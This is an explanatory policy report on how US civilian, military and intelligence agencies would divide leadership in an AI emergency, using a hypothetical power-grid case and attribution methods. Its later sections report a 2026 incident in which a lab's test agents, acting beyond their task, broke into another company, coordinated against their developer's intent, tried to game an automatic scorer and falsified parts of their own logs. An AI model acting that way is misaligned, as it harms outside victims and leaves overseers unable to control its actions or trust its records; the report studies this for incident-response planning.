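# Civilian and military leadership in an AI emergency that touches national security

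## Civilian and military roles in a domestic emergency

An AI emergency is a fast-moving incident that an AI system causes or drives and that neither the system's developer nor its victim can handle alone. A government facing one has to decide who runs the response. In most emergencies a civilian body does, such as a disaster agency after a flood, or a cybersecurity agency or the police after a hack. If the incident touches national security, the government may want its armed forces or intelligence services in charge, and it may have to choose before anyone knows what went wrong. The rules for that choice differ a good deal from country to country. Lawmakers and officials wrote most of them before AI agents existed, with hurricanes, riots, terrorism and ordinary hacking in mind.

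### Why civilians usually lead

The idea that soldiers deal with external threats and police with internal ones is fairly recent. *Mapping Evolving Internal Roles of the Armed Forces* (Schnabel and Krupanski, 2012) traces its general acceptance to the nineteenth century; before then, rulers often used armies against their own populations. The division held through the Cold War and loosened afterwards, as Western armed forces took on more work at home. Even so, governments in all 15 Western democracies surveyed turn to the armed forces at home in exceptional circumstances, when police and other civilian services cannot cope. All 15 use troops after natural disasters, which few people dispute, and the military's role in domestic counterterrorism has been growing.

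The main argument for civilian leadership is accountability, which matters even if civilians have no better judgement than officers. Voters can remove a president or a minister who handles an emergency badly, but not a general. In *To Support and Defend* (2022), an open letter published by War on the Rocks, eight former US defence secretaries and five former chairmen of the Joint Chiefs of Staff wrote that civilian leaders have "the right to be wrong". Under this principle, officers should voice their doubts and then carry out any lawful order, and the civilians who gave it must answer for the consequences. The signatories added that the military should usually support law enforcement rather than lead it. They also described the American system as deliberative by design, to prevent misuse of the armed forces' coercive power, but still able to respond quickly in a crisis. An AI emergency would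 strain that design because leaders may have only hours to deliberate.

Schnabel and Krupanski list several practical risks of using soldiers at home. Soldiers with little training for domestic work may misapply civil and criminal law. Spending on their domestic role may take money from civilian agencies, and the forces may become somewhat less ready for war. The two concede that not all of these risks have been documented empirically and treat them as forecasts. They also list benefits, with the same caveat. Armed forces can resolve some crises that civilian means cannot, and leaving heavy weapons and specialised technology with the military may keep the police from becoming more militarised.

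International commitments allow either arrangement. The OSCE's *Code of conduct on politico-military aspects of security* (1994), which the United States and most European governments accepted, requires any decision to give the armed forces an internal security mission to follow constitutional procedures and define the mission. Constitutionally established authorities must keep effective control throughout. The code also requires democratic political control of intelligence services and the police. It is politically but not legally binding.

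In the United States, the presumption of civilian leadership is under some pressure. Protect Democracy (2026), an advocacy group, quotes a warning from former service secretaries and retired four-star officers that domestic deployments, "once extraordinary, have become increasingly routine". They were referring to deployments for immigration enforcement and urban crime, sometimes over the objections of state and local officials. Those missions have little in common technically with a cyber incident, but each one makes it more normal for a president to turn to the military first.

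### Political control, lead, command and support

Arguments about the military "taking over" an emergency often run together four different things.

Political control is the authority of elected officials and their appointees to set the aims of an operation, approve it and stop it. In the United States, all three branches of government share this authority. The president sends orders through the civilian secretary of defense to the senior military commanders, Congress funds and oversees the military, and courts can rule an order illegal.

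The lead agency sets priorities and coordinates the other agencies, but it need not command anyone outside its own staff. Command is the narrower power to give binding orders to particular units. Support means lending people or equipment while another body keeps the lead.

In a hurricane, for example, the federal disaster agency leads. If its officials decide that reopening the road to a hospital comes first, Army engineers support them by clearing it. The officials can ask for this work but cannot give the engineers orders, because the engineers answer to their own officers. The president has political control over everyone involved. The Department of Defense's directive on military help to civilian agencies, *Defense Support of Civil Authorities (DSCA)* (2010), states that federal troops on such missions stay under federal military command at all times. Even specialists do not always separate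 leading a response from commanding troops. Schnabel and Krupanski describe domestic military operations as usually running under the "command and control of civilian agencies", which does not fit federal troops in the United States. The term they use elsewhere, civilian "mission leadership", accurately describes the civilian role there.

A defence body can take the lead without any loss of formal political control, since the president and the secretary of defense are both civilians. But that control may not work in practice. Brooks observes in *Civil–Military Relations in Democracy* that the relationship between officers, civilian leaders and the public affects accountability for how a country uses its military and how well the military performs. Civilian leaders who depend on a military agency for all their information about an incident may find it hard to overrule that agency.

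### The American bodies

Military leadership and leadership by an intelligence agency are also separate issues. Britain's signals intelligence agency, GCHQ, is a civilian organisation, while its American counterpart, the NSA, is part of the Department of Defense. Putting soldiers in charge raises concerns about force and the army's role in civilian life. The concerns about an intelligence agency are more about surveillance and secrecy, whether or not its staff wear uniform. The Pentagon also treats the two separately. Its directive on support to civilian authorities does not cover help from the department's intelligence components, which falls under other rules.

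Eight American bodies or offices matter most:

- The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) coordinates federal disaster relief.
- The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) helps civilian agencies and infrastructure companies defend their networks.
- The Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) investigates federal crimes, including hacking, and foreign spying inside the country.
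- The National Security Agency (NSA) collects foreign communications and helps protect the government's most sensitive networks.
- Cyber Command, a part of the armed forces, defends military networks and conducts operations in other people's.
- Northern Command is the military headquarters for defending the US homeland, and it directs much of the federal military's help to civilian agencies there.
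- The National Guard is a largely part-time military force with units in every state, which governors and the president can both call on.
- The Director of National Intelligence coordinates the intelligence agencies and advises the president.

CISA and FEMA, the two civilian agencies at the top of that list, have had a difficult period. CISA has lost roughly a third of its workforce and scaled back its help to infrastructure operators (McKay 2026, *Who's Going to Protect America's Infrastructure After Trump Gutted CISA?*). It had also gone nearly 22 months without a permanent director when the president nominated one in November 2026 (DiMolfetta 2026, *Trump nominates Palantir security chief Michael LoSapio to lead CISA*). FEMA received its first permanent administrator of the president's second term only in August 2026 (Frank 2026, *FEMA overhaul now likely as agency gets new leader backed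 by Congress*). In October the agency's chief told state officials to prepare to handle most disasters without federal help (Politico, relayed by Political Wire 2026, *FEMA Tells States to Handle Disasters On Their Own*). The lead on paper remains the same, but a civilian lead agency is now likelier to depend heavily on whoever still has the staff.

### Three legal statuses for US troops

American troops in the United States serve in one of three legal statuses. Two are named after the parts of the US Code (the collected federal statutes) that set them out.

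| Status | Who commands | Who pays | Who serves in it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Title 10 | The president | Federal government | Active-duty forces, and Guard members in federal service |
| Title 32 | The governor | Federal government | National Guard |
| State active duty | The governor | State government | National Guard |

The Congressional Research Service's *National Guard Civil Support in the District of Columbia* explains that Guard members in Title 32 status can carry out a federal mission while their governor keeps command. If the president instead mobilises them into federal service, command passes to the president. A technician in a Guard cyber unit could therefore do the same job two weeks in a row under different commanders and legal limits. The District of Columbia has no governor, and its Guard answers to the president in every status.

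When federal troops and state-commanded Guard members work on the same incident, they report through two chains of command. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2025) describes the usual remedy, a "dual-status commander". With the governor's consent, the Pentagon appoints one officer who takes federal orders for the federal troops and state orders for the Guard, while the two chains remain separate.

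### What makes an AI incident a national security matter

An AI incident can become a national security matter most obviously through its effects, such as a long blackout that reaches hospitals and military bases. It can also become one if officials believe that a foreign state or a terrorist group is behind it, if it exposes classified networks, or if the best evidence about it comes from an intelligence source that the government wants to protect.

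The AI system itself can be the reason, especially in a loss of control, when operators can no longer prevent, limit or reverse what the system does. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* argues that even a five per cent chance of the worst case should make this a national security priority. The figure reflects a judgement about how much risk a country should accept and is not a measured probability. The institute, a research organisation, also ran two tabletop exercises and found that participants had a poor grasp of what a loss of control could entail. It proposes a warning scale from 0 to 5. At level 1, signs of trouble appear only in research or controlled tests; level 4 includes measurable harm, and at level 5 corrective measures no longer work. The scale grades evidence and harm, so a government would still need a rule for who takes charge at each level.

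An AI emergency can touch national security because of its effects or because of who caused it, and the two can call for different responses. A teenager's experiment could black out a city, while a foreign intelligence operation could do no visible damage. Severe effects call for disaster relief whoever caused them, but a hostile actor calls for investigators, intelligence officers and perhaps soldiers. Calling an emergency a national security matter therefore does little to settle who should lead. American doctrine distinguishes homeland defence from homeland security. The Pentagon leads in homeland defence, which means military protection of the country's territory, people or critical assets against a threat or aggression. It usually plays a supporting role in homeland security, which includes help after disasters. The Congressional Research Service notes that the president decides which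 label applies.

In *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, a study for the research organisation RAND, Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) found no clear thresholds for when a loss of control over an AI system should trigger an emergency response. They also found no shared framework among governments for analysing such incidents.

### A running example: the power operator

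Suppose that AI agents, programs that pursue a goal through many steps with little human supervision, get into the network of a regional power operator in the United States and begin to disrupt it, leaving some customers without electricity. The operator is a private company and cannot remove the agents on its own. Investigators find that some of the agents are running in a commercial data centre inside the country, on rented servers shared with other customers. They do not know where the rest are running, who started them, which developer's model they use or whether any human wanted this to happen. This case is hypothetical, but in July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test.

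Officials would face these questions, several of them on the first day:

- Which agency leads at the start, and what discovery would justify moving the lead to the Pentagon or an intelligence agency?
- Is this an attack, an accident or an AI system acting on its own, and how could investigators tell?
- What happens if the government blames a foreign state and turns out to be wrong?
- Who may ask the military for help, and who has to approve the request?
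- May troops enter the data centre, seize the servers or switch them off?
- May Cyber Command or the NSA act against computers inside the United States?
- Could the governor send a National Guard cyber unit sooner, and whose orders would it follow?
- Who may read the traffic on the rented servers, given that some of it belongs to other customers?
- If the best evidence is classified, how much can officials tell the operator, the model's developer and the people without power?

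## When the lead passes to defence or intelligence agencies in the United States

Officials dealing with the agents in the power operator's network would start from a ten-year-old plan, Presidential Policy Directive 41, which Barack Obama signed in July 2016. It sets out who does what in a cyber incident. MeriTalk's *New White House Directive Amps Up Federal Cyber Response* quotes his homeland security adviser, Lisa Monaco, explaining that the directive was needed because companies and citizens too often had to ask "who do I call for help?" after an attack.

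The White House's *Presidential Policy Directive* (2016) defines a cyber incident broadly enough to cover AI, though it does not mention it. Any event on a computer network counts if it endangers computers, the information on them or the infrastructure they control, even if nobody intended harm. The agents would therefore qualify whether a foreign state had sent them or a careless customer had left them running. The lead agencies are brought in when an incident is "significant", meaning that it is likely to do demonstrable harm to national security, foreign relations, the economy, public confidence, civil liberties or public health and safety. A blackout that had already reached people's homes would probably meet that test.

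### Three jobs and three lead agencies

The directive divides the federal response into three jobs that go on at the same time, each with its own lead agency:

- Threat response means investigating the incident, collecting evidence, working out who is responsible and finding ways to stop them. The FBI leads it.
- Asset response means helping the victim protect and repair its systems, and warning others with the same weakness. CISA leads it, having absorbed the Homeland Security centre that the directive names.
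- Intelligence support means pulling together what the government knows about the threat and identifying what it does not know. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence leads it.

In the power case, the FBI would want the rented servers as evidence, while CISA's specialists helped the operator shut the agents out and warned other utilities with similar equipment. The intelligence director's staff would check whether any agency had information about foreign involvement. The Department of Energy would help the other agencies understand how the disruption affected the power supply. The operator would still manage its own customers, staff and finances, because federal agencies typically leave these to a private victim.

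The directive puts the FBI in charge of threat response, and its stated reason is that significant incidents often involve at least the possibility of a foreign state. Under that reasoning, evidence pointing abroad supports keeping the investigation with the FBI, though many people would expect it to move to the military or the NSA.

The three lead agencies coordinate through a Cyber Unified Coordination Group. The White House can set one up for a particular incident, and two or more of the agencies concerned can ask for one. The government must form a group if a significant incident hits a company on a Homeland Security list of operators whose failure could be catastrophic for a region or the country. A regional power company could well be on that list. The group's members agree on priorities and share information, and they can bring in the operator and the state government. Each agency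 keeps control of its own people and equipment unless the agency heads agree otherwise.

Disputes go up to the Cyber Response Group, a White House committee that includes the Pentagon, the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the NSA and civilian departments, and from there to the National Security Council. If an incident also does physical damage, the White House's *Annex to the Directive on United States Cyber Incident Coordination* (2016) requires the cyber group to combine with whoever is managing the physical effects. In a long blackout, that would probably be FEMA.

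### The severity scale

Federal agencies rate cyber incidents on a common scale, which the White House released with the directive. This scale is separate from the one the Institute for Security and Technology has proposed for loss of control.

| Level | Name | Expected effect |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Baseline | Unconfirmed or of no consequence |
| 1 | Low | Unlikely to affect public safety, national security, the economy or similar interests |
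| 2 | Medium | May affect those interests |
| 3 | High | Likely to have a demonstrable effect on them |
| 4 | Severe | Likely to have a significant effect on them |
| 5 | Emergency | Imminent threat to wide-scale infrastructure services, the stability of the national government or American lives |

Incidents at level 3 and above are "significant". The agents might start at level 3, with some customers without power, and reach level 5 if they spread to other operators. A higher rating would bring in more senior officials and more resources, but the FBI, CISA and the intelligence director would still lead the same three jobs. The scale measures effects, so officials could rate the incident on the first day without knowing who or what was behind it.

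### Whether the 2016 plan still applies

Directive 41 appears to still be in force. Donald Trump signed two national security memoranda in June 2026, and neither revoked it. NSPM-11, on AI in the national security agencies, replaced one earlier memorandum. NSPM-12, on the government's most sensitive networks, replaced two directives, from 1990 and 2022, according to HSToday's *Trump Signs NSPM-12, Overhauling Cybersecurity Rules for National Security Systems*.

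The institutions around the directive have changed more than its text. Congress created CISA in 2018 and later added a National Cyber Director, who coordinates cyber policy from the White House. Trump's 2026 orders then gave several agencies new AI-related jobs without explaining how those jobs fit the 2016 plan. An official at the Department of Energy could still look up who is in charge of the power case in Directive 41, but might reasonably wonder whether the White House would follow it.

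### What would move the lead

The directive does not automatically give the Pentagon the lead, even at level 5. For the most critical operators, it automatically sets up a coordination group, and the civilian agencies keep their usual roles. In practice, four things could still change who leads.

One is a finding by the president that a foreign state has used the agents to carry out an armed attack on the country. The incident would then become a matter of homeland defence, in which the Pentagon leads. The directive does not define an armed attack. The judgement would probably depend on how much damage and injury the agents had caused and who had sent them, and evidence on both could be limited in the first days. Even with the Pentagon in the lead, the operator would need civilian help to get its network running again, since military action abroad would not do that.

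The president could also move the lead without any such finding. Directive 41 is a president's instruction to his own officials, and a later president can replace it or make an exception for one incident. But a new directive could not override a statute. Statutes set CISA's basic duties, and others limit what troops and intelligence agencies may do inside the country.

The handover is closest to automatic when an incident reaches a military system. Under the White House annex, the defence secretary manages both threat and asset response on the Pentagon's networks, and the Director of National Intelligence does the same for the intelligence agencies' networks. If the agents moved from the power operator into computers at an Air Force base, the Pentagon would run the response on the base's network, and the FBI and CISA would keep their roles at the operator. If the base only lost its electricity,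 the annex would not transfer any responsibilities, because the agents would not have touched a military network.

A shortage of civilian capacity would be harder to see from outside. The annex requires each agency to have procedures for an incident too big for its normal staff, including extra people, premises and dedicated leadership, but it has no rule for transferring the lead if those run out. CISA could ask for military specialists, who would work in a supporting role. But if most of the people who understood the agents' behaviour came from the Pentagon or the NSA, the lead could in practice pass to those agencies without anyone signing an order. CISA's condition therefore matters more than its place in the plan might suggest.

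### The June 2026 order and memoranda

The shift towards defence and intelligence agencies in 2026 began with AI models that were very good at finding security flaws. Axios' *Trump hobbled top cyber agency just as AI learned to hack* (2026) reported in May that CISA had taken a secondary role in the response to Anthropic's Mythos and similar models. The White House's National Cyber Director led the early calls with companies, and CISA's acting director, Nick Andersen, joined them. An industry source told Axios that cuts at CISA had left companies less sure who should receive their threat intelligence.

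On June 2 Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). It spreads the work across several agencies:

- The Treasury has to set up a clearinghouse with AI companies and infrastructure operators, in consultation with the National Cyber Director, the NSA and CISA. Its job is to find software flaws, check them and get them patched in a sensible order.
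- The Treasury, the NSA and CISA jointly design a voluntary scheme for giving the government early access to powerful models. The NSA's director decides which models it covers, through a classified testing process.
- CISA issues instructions for defending civilian federal networks. It also helps hospitals, community banks and local utilities get better security tools.
- The attorney general gives priority to prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers.

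The order's stated reason is that advanced AI raises "new national security considerations that require coordinated action" across agencies. It also rejects any mandatory licence for new models, in keeping with the administration's view that heavy regulation would hold back American companies. It does not explain why the Treasury should run a clearinghouse for software flaws, which is close to CISA's usual work. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes the order as treating AI as both a strategic asset and a new means of attack. That helps explain why the order includes the NSA, which has an interest in both.

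The order deals almost entirely with preparation, such as patching systems and testing models before release. It assigns nobody to lead the response if agents get into a power company. The Brennan Center, a legal research and advocacy group, describes CISA, one of the three agencies in the testing scheme, as "in tatters" and questions whether the division of labour can work with an agency so weak.

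*National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (White House, 2026), signed by Trump on June 5, gives the defence and intelligence agencies a larger role in dealing with AI companies. The Pentagon (which the memorandum calls the Department of War), the Department of Energy, the intelligence director and the NSA had 120 days to develop partnerships with willing companies to protect advanced AI from theft and attack. These may include sharing threat intelligence, running joint tests, vetting staff and improving data centre security. In the power case, the firm that owned the data centre might already know people at the NSA and call them first, regardless of CISA's role under Directive 41.

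The memorandum also defines "AI incident response", but the rest of its public text never uses the term, so it assigns that work to no one. A planned classified annex may assign it. The definition would also fit the power case poorly. It covers the response to AI systems that lose data or perform worse than they should because of a malfunction or an attack, whereas the agents in the operator's network may be performing as well as ever.

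Trump justified the memorandum by saying that earlier administrations had slowed AI adoption with bureaucracy and made the government dependent on single suppliers while rival countries pressed ahead. Government Executive's *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* (2026) emphasised a second aim, protecting the systems from foreign theft and manipulation. Critics objected mainly to the risks to civil liberties. In *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), the privacy group EPIC argued that the text pays only lip service to constitutional rights and privacy. EPIC was concerned with how agencies use AI, so its objection would apply in an emergency only if those agencies took a leading part in the response.

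NSPM-12 followed on June 12. It strengthens the NSA's authority over national security systems, the networks that handle the government's most sensitive work, and lets the NSA's director issue emergency directives to the agencies that run them (National Law Review, 2026). A private power operator's network would not normally be a national security system.

### The Clayton task force

On October 4 Trump named his Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton, to lead a new AI task force called the Super Intelligence Force, after Trump's preferred name for AI. According to ABC News' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026), the other leaders are Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer; Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission; and Scott Kupor, head of the federal personnel office. They report to the president and his chief of staff, Susie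 Wiles. Trump said the group would coordinate federal work on AI, keep the country in the lead and protect Americans' interests.

The task force adopted its charter on October 15 (Gold, 2026, *White House's AI task force gets to work*). That started a 120-day term, ending in mid-February 2027. The task force also asked the president's science advisers for a report on AI risks, covering cybersecurity and infrastructure, biosecurity, and the control of AI models.

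Kupor explained the administration's reasoning in an interview for *Inside Trump's new AI playbook* (Curi, 2026). He said detailed rules based on today's knowledge could go out of date almost at once and have unintended effects, so the group would look for a lighter approach. He and other officials also think that outside audits and direct reports to company boards can achieve much of what regulation would, because securities law gives those reports serious consequences. Curi expected Clayton to bring some order to an administration split between officials who want more oversight and others, including Michael, who worry about slowing companies down. Clayton also has experience of industry self-regulation from chairing the Securities and Exchange Commission. These reasons for choosing him to coordinate policy have little to do with running an emergency.

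The results so far are also mostly policy. The Express Tribune's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* (2026) reported on a November meeting about how to get infrastructure operators to describe such attacks without fear of legal consequences. In early December, Stan's *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (2026) reported that six leading companies had agreed to hire outside safety auditors by December 31 and had set January dates for control standards and board reviews.

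### Leading policy and leading a response

Leading AI policy means deciding, over months, what companies should report, how to test models and whether the country needs new laws. Whoever leads an emergency response has to decide within hours which substation to protect first, whom to warn and when the operator can safely reconnect its systems. Nothing announced about the task force puts it in charge of emergency response. In the power case, the chain set out in Directive 41 would not include it.

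Clayton himself would have one, since his office already leads intelligence support under the directive. He could tell the coordination group what the intelligence agencies knew about the agents, but heading the task force would not let him give orders to the FBI or CISA. In a real emergency, people might confuse his two positions. The president has one official in charge of AI and might well turn to him first when AI agents cause a blackout.

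Michael, the Pentagon's representative on the task force, is responsible for the part of its work closest to incident response. According to Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, Michael is to build a system for AI companies to warn the government early about breaches, hacks and similar problems. The group's leaders warned companies in October that they would not tolerate "delayed notification". Their first case involved an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications.

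If the developer of the model behind the agents reported a problem through this system, a Pentagon official's project could learn of it before CISA did. That need not change who leads. Directive 41 requires whichever agency first hears of an incident to tell the others quickly, and a single place to report would help companies that are unsure whom to call. But the agency that hears of an incident first has a good chance of shaping how everyone else sees it. If the Pentagon suspected an attack, others might start from that assumption too. Clear rules for immediately passing reports to the FBI and CISA would reduce this risk.

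Vinh Nguyen, a former chief AI officer at the NSA, saw a gap here soon after Trump announced the task force. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Five Ways to Make the New AI Task Force a Success*, he called for incident-response protocols and suggested that the task force and an industry body jointly decide how companies should notify the government of major incidents. He cited the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents as one example. His NSA background makes it hard to dismiss the argument as civilian agencies defending their own authority.

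### CISA's position

CISA is not among the task force's leaders. Geller (2026), in *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges*, noted its absence the day after the announcement, and a month later the agency was still missing from public discussion of the group. Experts told Geller (2026), in *As the White House touts its AI task force*, that the task force could struggle to work with infrastructure operators without CISA. The White House's *President Trump Unleashes Whole-of-Government Effort to Protect America's Critical Infrastructure* (2026), a statement from late November, presents the administration's work as a single effort and describes a coordinated programme across the government to modernise federal systems.

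CISA still leads asset response despite its exclusion from a policy group. The loss of about a third of its staff is a more direct problem. Cybersecurity Dive reported more than a thousand departures, including many of the agency's experts on AI security, whom it would most need in the power case. According to the Brennan Center, the administration has also forced out nearly all of CISA's senior career officials and proposed cutting its budget by a further $700 million. The White House has defended earlier cuts as a return to the agency's core mission of protecting networks and infrastructure, after what it called censorship under the previous administration. That argument would justify closing particular programmes, but it does not explain the loss of AI security specialists, whose work is part of the core mission.

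CISA's leaders have insisted that it can still do the job, and Andersen said in June that it was ready to play a leading role in carrying out the executive order. *CISA outlines internal plan to swiftly address cyber, infrastructure threats* (DiMolfetta, 2026) describes a response plan that the agency gave its staff in November. The plan sets out what senior officials need to know about major risks, national preparedness and CISA's own ability to respond, in terms familiar from military and intelligence planning. The shared vocabulary could make it easier to work with the Pentagon, and clear reports on CISA's capacity would show the White House early on when the agency needed help, but the plan cannot replace the people who have left.

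Some outsiders want to give CISA more responsibility. *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector* (Johnson, 2026) covers an August report that urged the government to treat AI as a separate critical infrastructure sector, with CISA as the lead agency for protecting models and data centres. In the power case, CISA would then have a clear claim to work with the data centre and the model's developer as well as the power company. It would also have to help all three at once, with far fewer people than it used to have.

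## Telling an attack from an accident or an AI system acting on its own

Whether the disruption at the power operator was an armed attack depends partly on who or what caused it, and on whose behalf. Judging this is called attribution. Investigators have decades of practice attributing hacking by people, but with AI agents they must also consider that nobody may have ordered the attack.

### Five explanations

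Investigators in the power case would have at least five explanations to test.

| Explanation | What happened | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| State operation | A government, or a group working for one, directed the agents | Intelligence on planning or orders; theft of secrets with little resale value |
| Crime | People used the agents to make money | A ransom demand; theft of data that criminals can sell |
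| Hijacked system | An outsider took over agents that someone else was running for an ordinary purpose | A stolen login or planted instructions in the agents' records |
| Operator error | Someone gave the agents the wrong task, target or permissions | A careless instruction that the agents carried out as written |
| Autonomous misbehaviour | The agents did harm that no human directed and their developer did not intend | A harmless instruction, followed by actions it did not call for |

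Irregular's *Emergent cyber behavior* distinguishes an agent that an attacker exploits from an agent that is itself the attacker. The difference matters to the police because, when an agent has been hijacked, they can look for the culprit.

Operator error and autonomous misbehaviour are harder to separate, and one incident can involve both. Before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, the company had reduced their safeguards to measure how well they could hack. It had also given many of them tasks that the testers didn't know were impossible. Sabin (2026) reports in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* that the company's training had sometimes rewarded models for using unintended methods. People were responsible for all of this, but nobody told the agents to attack another company, so the incident counts as autonomous misbehaviour. This mix of causes might matter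 a good deal to a court, but it would matter less to a president deciding whether to put the Pentagon in charge, since neither explanation involves an enemy.

### From the machine to the sponsor

Investigators usually attribute an attack in layers. They first try to find which computers sent the malicious traffic and where those computers are. They then look for the operator, the person or organisation controlling the computers, and for any sponsor behind the operator. Finding one layer does not tell them the next. A criminal in Ohio can rent a server in Shanghai, and investigators who identify a hacker by name may still not know whether a government was paying the hacker.

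In the power case, investigators have part of the machine layer, the rented servers in the American data centre. The data centre's records should show which customer rented them, how that customer paid and when the computing load rose. Those records could lead investigators to the operator or to the wrong person. According to OpenAI, its agents attacked Hugging Face from an application that a customer was running at Modal, a cloud company. Anyone relying on Modal's account records would have traced the attack to that customer, who was another victim.

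AI agents add a layer, the model, between the machine and the operator. Investigators who identify the model know which developer to ask for records, but not who was using the model. If it is open-weight, meaning that anyone can download and run it, the developer may have no records of its use. There may also be no human intent behind the incident, since the operator may not know what its agents are doing and there may be no sponsor.

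### Who knew what in the Hugging Face intrusion

*The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident* (Covino, Mittelsteadt and O'Brien) describes the July intrusion as the first known case of an AI system choosing a target and attacking it from start to finish against its developer's intentions. For more than a week, neither company fully understood what had happened.

On July 16, Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) described an intrusion run entirely by an autonomous AI system. The company did not know which model the attacker had used, and it named no operator. It had reported the incident to law enforcement agencies but did not specify which ones or when. On July 21, OpenAI (2026) announced that its own models were responsible.

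| Date in 2026 | Hugging Face | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| July 11–13 | Agents enter its production systems; it cuts off their access by July 13 | Does not know that its agents are attacking another company |
| July 16 | Discloses an AI attacker of unknown origin | Has not connected the attack with its own tests |
| July 17 | Receives a query from OpenAI | Asks, as a customer, whether the attack affected its data |
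| July 19 | Has not publicly named an operator | Receives an alert about its own agents and begins stopping the test |
| July 20 | Confirms that some of the two companies' evidence matches | Concludes that its agents were probably involved |
| July 21 | Is investigating jointly with OpenAI | Announces that its models were responsible |

Stolen credentials, the passwords and digital keys that open accounts, linked the attack on Hugging Face to OpenAI's agents. On July 20 OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored, and contacted Hugging Face so that it could cancel them. Hugging Face had already cancelled two of them because its attacker had taken them. Hugging Face also told OpenAI that its investigation had turned up the name of an OpenAI server. That name alone would have proved little, since OpenAI might have been another victim. SANS ISC's *When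 the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* calls Hugging Face's July 16 account "the victim's view" and treats the attacker's identity as something only OpenAI could add.

Published accounts differ on several dates, partly because they refer to different events. Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, quotes Hugging Face's later timeline, which starts on July 9 with the earliest agent action the company could recover. OpenAI says the agents broke into Hugging Face's production systems on July 11. Both dates can be right, because the agents spent the intervening time preparing elsewhere.

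*Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) relies on a talk by OpenAI and dates OpenAI's customer query to July 16, but the company's written report gives July 17. Press accounts date OpenAI's discovery to July 18 or 19. According to the written report, an alert on July 19 revealed suspicious activity inside OpenAI's own network, and staff connected it with Hugging Face the next day.

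It is unclear when the FBI first received a report of the attack. Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* cites a Reuters report that OpenAI noticed the attack only after someone had notified the FBI. Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, could not establish when that happened, and the FBI declined to comment. But Hugging Face had told a law enforcement agency by July 16, so the authorities had a report of an AI attacker at least four days before OpenAI recognised the agents as its own.

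Two staff members of the independent evaluator METR and a researcher from Redwood Research then spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' records. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), published on August 26, found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged messages although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart. About 700 of them joined the attack.

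METR's findings also changed the account of the agents' motive, five weeks after OpenAI had named itself as their operator. In July both companies had said that the agents were after the answers to a test of hacking skill. METR concluded that they seemed more interested in how the automatic scorer worked. Many could already produce the required answers, but expected the scorer to reject them because the agents had cheated.

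### Reading the evidence

Hugging Face recovered more than 17,000 recorded events and used AI to analyse them in hours, a job that would normally take days. The records showed that the attacker was an AI system, apparently built on software for security research, but not who was running it. Speed and volume are good evidence of automation, but a spy agency, a criminal gang and a testing laboratory can all run fast agents.

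Some traces are better evidence of intent. Forlini reports that Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's technical account, told readers that the agents made every destructive request to the company's cloud systems in a mode that only simulates the result. This is evidence against sabotage, but much weaker evidence against espionage, since spies also try not to break things.

Once investigators have confirmed one example of a behaviour, they can look for it elsewhere. Claims Journal's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Probed Hugging Face for Weaknesses* (2026) describes how Jonas Wiedermann-Moeller, an independent researcher, linked OpenAI's agents to earlier probing of Hugging Face that began on May 13. Two outside experts agreed with him, though neither the researchers nor OpenAI found evidence that the probing was part of the July attack. In a case involving the software repository RubyGems,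 OpenAI's employees reportedly learned that their AI was responsible only after an outside safety group found the activity. But such matching was little use in mid-July, before anyone had identified the first example. A capable attacker could also imitate a known pattern.

The developer's logs can contain the agents' instructions, actions and written reasoning. METR had about 1,300 such transcripts, which showed agents discussing whether the attack fell outside their task and joining it anyway. These records need checking too, because in roughly 7% of the transcripts agents had falsified parts of the record, making one command appear to be another. METR saw only small tests and thought the agents were trying to fool the automatic scorer, not people, but it could not rule out better-hidden changes. Investigators can compare the developer's logs with the victim's, which the agents would have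 to falsify separately.

Intelligence on intent is most useful when there is a government to watch. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used its model Claude in a cyber-espionage campaign. Covino and colleagues note that Claude carried out most of the operations by itself, under human direction and supervision. Victims of that campaign and of OpenAI's agents might have seen similar traffic on their networks. But the Chinese campaign had human operators and a sponsor, whose messages an intelligence agency could hope to intercept. No one ordered OpenAI's agents to attack Hugging Face, so even excellent intelligence on foreign governments could not have found such an order.

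### Putting numbers on the judgement

Investigators can combine such evidence using Bayes' rule. They start with a probability for each explanation, multiply it by the likelihood of seeing the new evidence if that explanation were true, and rescale the results to add up to 1. The figures below are illustrative rather than measured. For simplicity, they compare only three explanations for an intrusion like the one at Hugging Face.

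| | State | Criminals | A lab's own agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting probability | 0.60 | 0.35 | 0.05 |
| Likelihood of machine-speed activity | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| Probability after that evidence | 0.61 | 0.24 | 0.15 |
| Likelihood that the intruder takes only benchmark answers | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.8 |
| Probability after both pieces of evidence | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.89 |

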